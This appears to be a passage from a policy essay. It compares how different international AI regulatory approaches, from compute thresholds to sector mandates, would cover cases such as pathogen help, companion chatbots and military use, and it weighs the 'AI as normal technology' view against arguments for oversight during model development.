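The upstream rules handle this case badly. If a companion runs on a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, inspectors will check whether the model can help with pathogens but may never examine how it talks to a lonely fourteen-year-old. They won't inspect a smaller model at all. No capability threshold applies, since most chatbots can hold a sympathetic conversation. The purpose test doesn't cover companions either, because the companies sell a lawful product.

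Leaving companion chatbots out of an international treaty might still be right. The operator has customers in the country where the harm occurs, so the government there can fine it or block its product without waiting for an agreement between the United States and China.

### The results side by side

The table shows what each rule covers and when. "No" means the rule gives an institution no useful authority over the danger in that case.

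| Case | Sector mandate | Purpose test | Control list | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a pathogen | No | The user, usually after misuse | Exported weights only | Probably, before release | Yes, before release | Yes, before release |
| Small virus-design model | No | The user, usually after misuse | No | No | Only after a special biology test | Yes, once declared |
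| Unreleased research model | No | No | No | Perhaps, during training | Yes, but late | Yes, but late |
| Attacks with open models | The victims' defences | The attackers, afterwards | No | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes, but after release |
| Commercial model in military use | No | Only uses that states have banned | No | The model, not its use | The model, not its use | The model, not its use |
| Teams of agents | The finished product, in regulated fields | No | No | The model, not the team | The model, not the team | The model, not the team |
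| Companion chatbots | Yes, once on sale | No | No | Large models, but for other dangers | No | Large models, but for other dangers |

The sector mandate and the capability threshold miss nearly opposite cases. A sector body can act on sepsis software and companion chatbots because businesses have to release these products to patients or customers, where officials can examine them. It has no product to examine when a novice works alone or a laboratory uses a model internally. The capability threshold covers both cases but misses harm from how people arrange or sell an ordinary model.

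The control list does worst because two of the cases involve weights that anyone can download, and four involve no export. The list would do better if the cases included chip smuggling, which is closer to what export controls are for.

The purpose test rarely covers anything harmless, because someone has to be pursuing a prohibited end, but it usually applies only after that person has started. Compute thresholds apply early but cover many harmless models, and lowering one far enough to include Evo 1 would cover many more. A hazard mandate for biology also covers much innocent research, though drafters can reduce the burden by asking most laboratories for only a short declaration.

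The mixed rule covers more of the dangerous models than any other rule, but it has the same gap for military use as the thresholds and does little about teams or companions. Adding those harms to its list would bring it close to a mandate over all AI, which states are much less likely to accept from a body with inspectors.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

These opposite gaps reflect a long-running dispute about where to regulate AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their argument starts from the stages between an invention and its effects. In Narayanan's slides on the essay, developers first create a method, such as a language model, then companies build products with it, some people adopt those products early, and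 eventually others adapt to them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even transformative effects will unfold slowly, according to a talk announcement from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

If that is right, regulators who watch uses have two advantages over those who watch models. They have better information, because a request for a persuasive email may not show whether it is for advertising or fraud, while a mail provider that sees the email go to 10,000 strangers can judge much better. They also have time, since hospitals and banks take years to change how they work. A May 2025 post by Kapoor and Narayanan is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". On this view, an institution that waited for a model to cross a threshold would be watching the wrong thing.

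For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response by oliviahelens, summarises their warning that drastic measures against superintelligence will make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. They don't oppose regulation in general. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

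Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task and users keep finding new ways to get more out of it after release. They also argue that safeguards are unreliable, since users find ways around them, and that dangerous abilities spread. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers limited access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them publicly. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT.

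By the time a sector regulator learns what such a model can do, anyone may have a copy. The people most likely to misuse it are criminals and hostile governments, who don't apply for licences. Anderljung and colleagues accept that sector rules are valuable but expect them to leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed, so they want oversight to begin during development. Schwab and colleagues restated the central point in 2026, arguing that no single application reveals a model's capabilities.

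The companion chatbots and the sepsis software support Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already used a sepsis tool as an example. That tool did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The agent teams add another reason to examine the finished product, because the same model produced very different programs depending on how the researchers organised the work. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this, observing that a model's abilities change with the tools people give it, and they wanted monitoring to continue after release. But the teams in the experiment had gained no dangerous ability. Their agents were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program or to fix the harm they found.

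The novice with a pathogen is much harder to fit into an account based on slow adoption. Hospitals have to change their routines before AI can transform medicine, but one person with working instructions could start an outbreak. Resilience measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines still help, but they would have to work against a pathogen that nobody has prepared for. A safety test before an AI model is released could make that situation less likely.

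AI research inside a laboratory is another exception to slow adoption, because the company that invents the method is also its first user. Anthropic can use a new model the day it finishes training, without waiting for a hospital or bank to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster progress on benchmarks isn't yet an effect on the world, and Lorica's caution that METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers gives that reply some support. Anthropic's November announcement also fits their claim about thresholds in one respect, since nothing sudden happened that day. But a treaty threshold only has to set when inspections start, and it can do that without marking a sudden change.

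Officials' chances to intervene depend largely on how many people have to cooperate before harm occurs. They have many chances if a product causes harm only when a company sells it and thousands of customers use it, but few if one user or one laboratory is enough, and most of those come before release.

The small virus-design model is a problem for both ways of drawing scope. Its users are scientists doing useful work, so a rule about uses gives no grounds to restrict it. Anderljung and colleagues leave narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI and recommend more targeted rules for them. They expect developers of dangerous narrow models to intend the danger, or at least foresee it, which makes it easier to hold them liable. Their example is the drug-design system that researchers deliberately set to look for toxic molecules. Evo 1's developers had no such aim, and a later model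 like it could gain a dangerous ability as a side effect of becoming better at biology. Its developers might then not be liable.

Neither position covers the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon very well. The dispute is plainly about use, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the user is the government that would write and enforce the rule. Safety tests during development wouldn't settle it either, because a model can pass them all and still be used in a surveillance programme.

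In November, the NCSC found old weaknesses and recommended ordinary precautions, so the cyberattacks looked like good evidence for regulating uses. On 1 December, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though it contained no planted flaw. The NCSC still recommended defensive measures: exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours.

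That advice is consistent with resilience, but a deadline of hours leaves little time for slow adjustment. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly matched or improved on new results within one to two years. If open models reach the December level that quickly, a hospital that needs three years to replace its old equipment won't be ready. Holding back the weights of the most capable models would give the hospital more time, but it would still have to replace the equipment.
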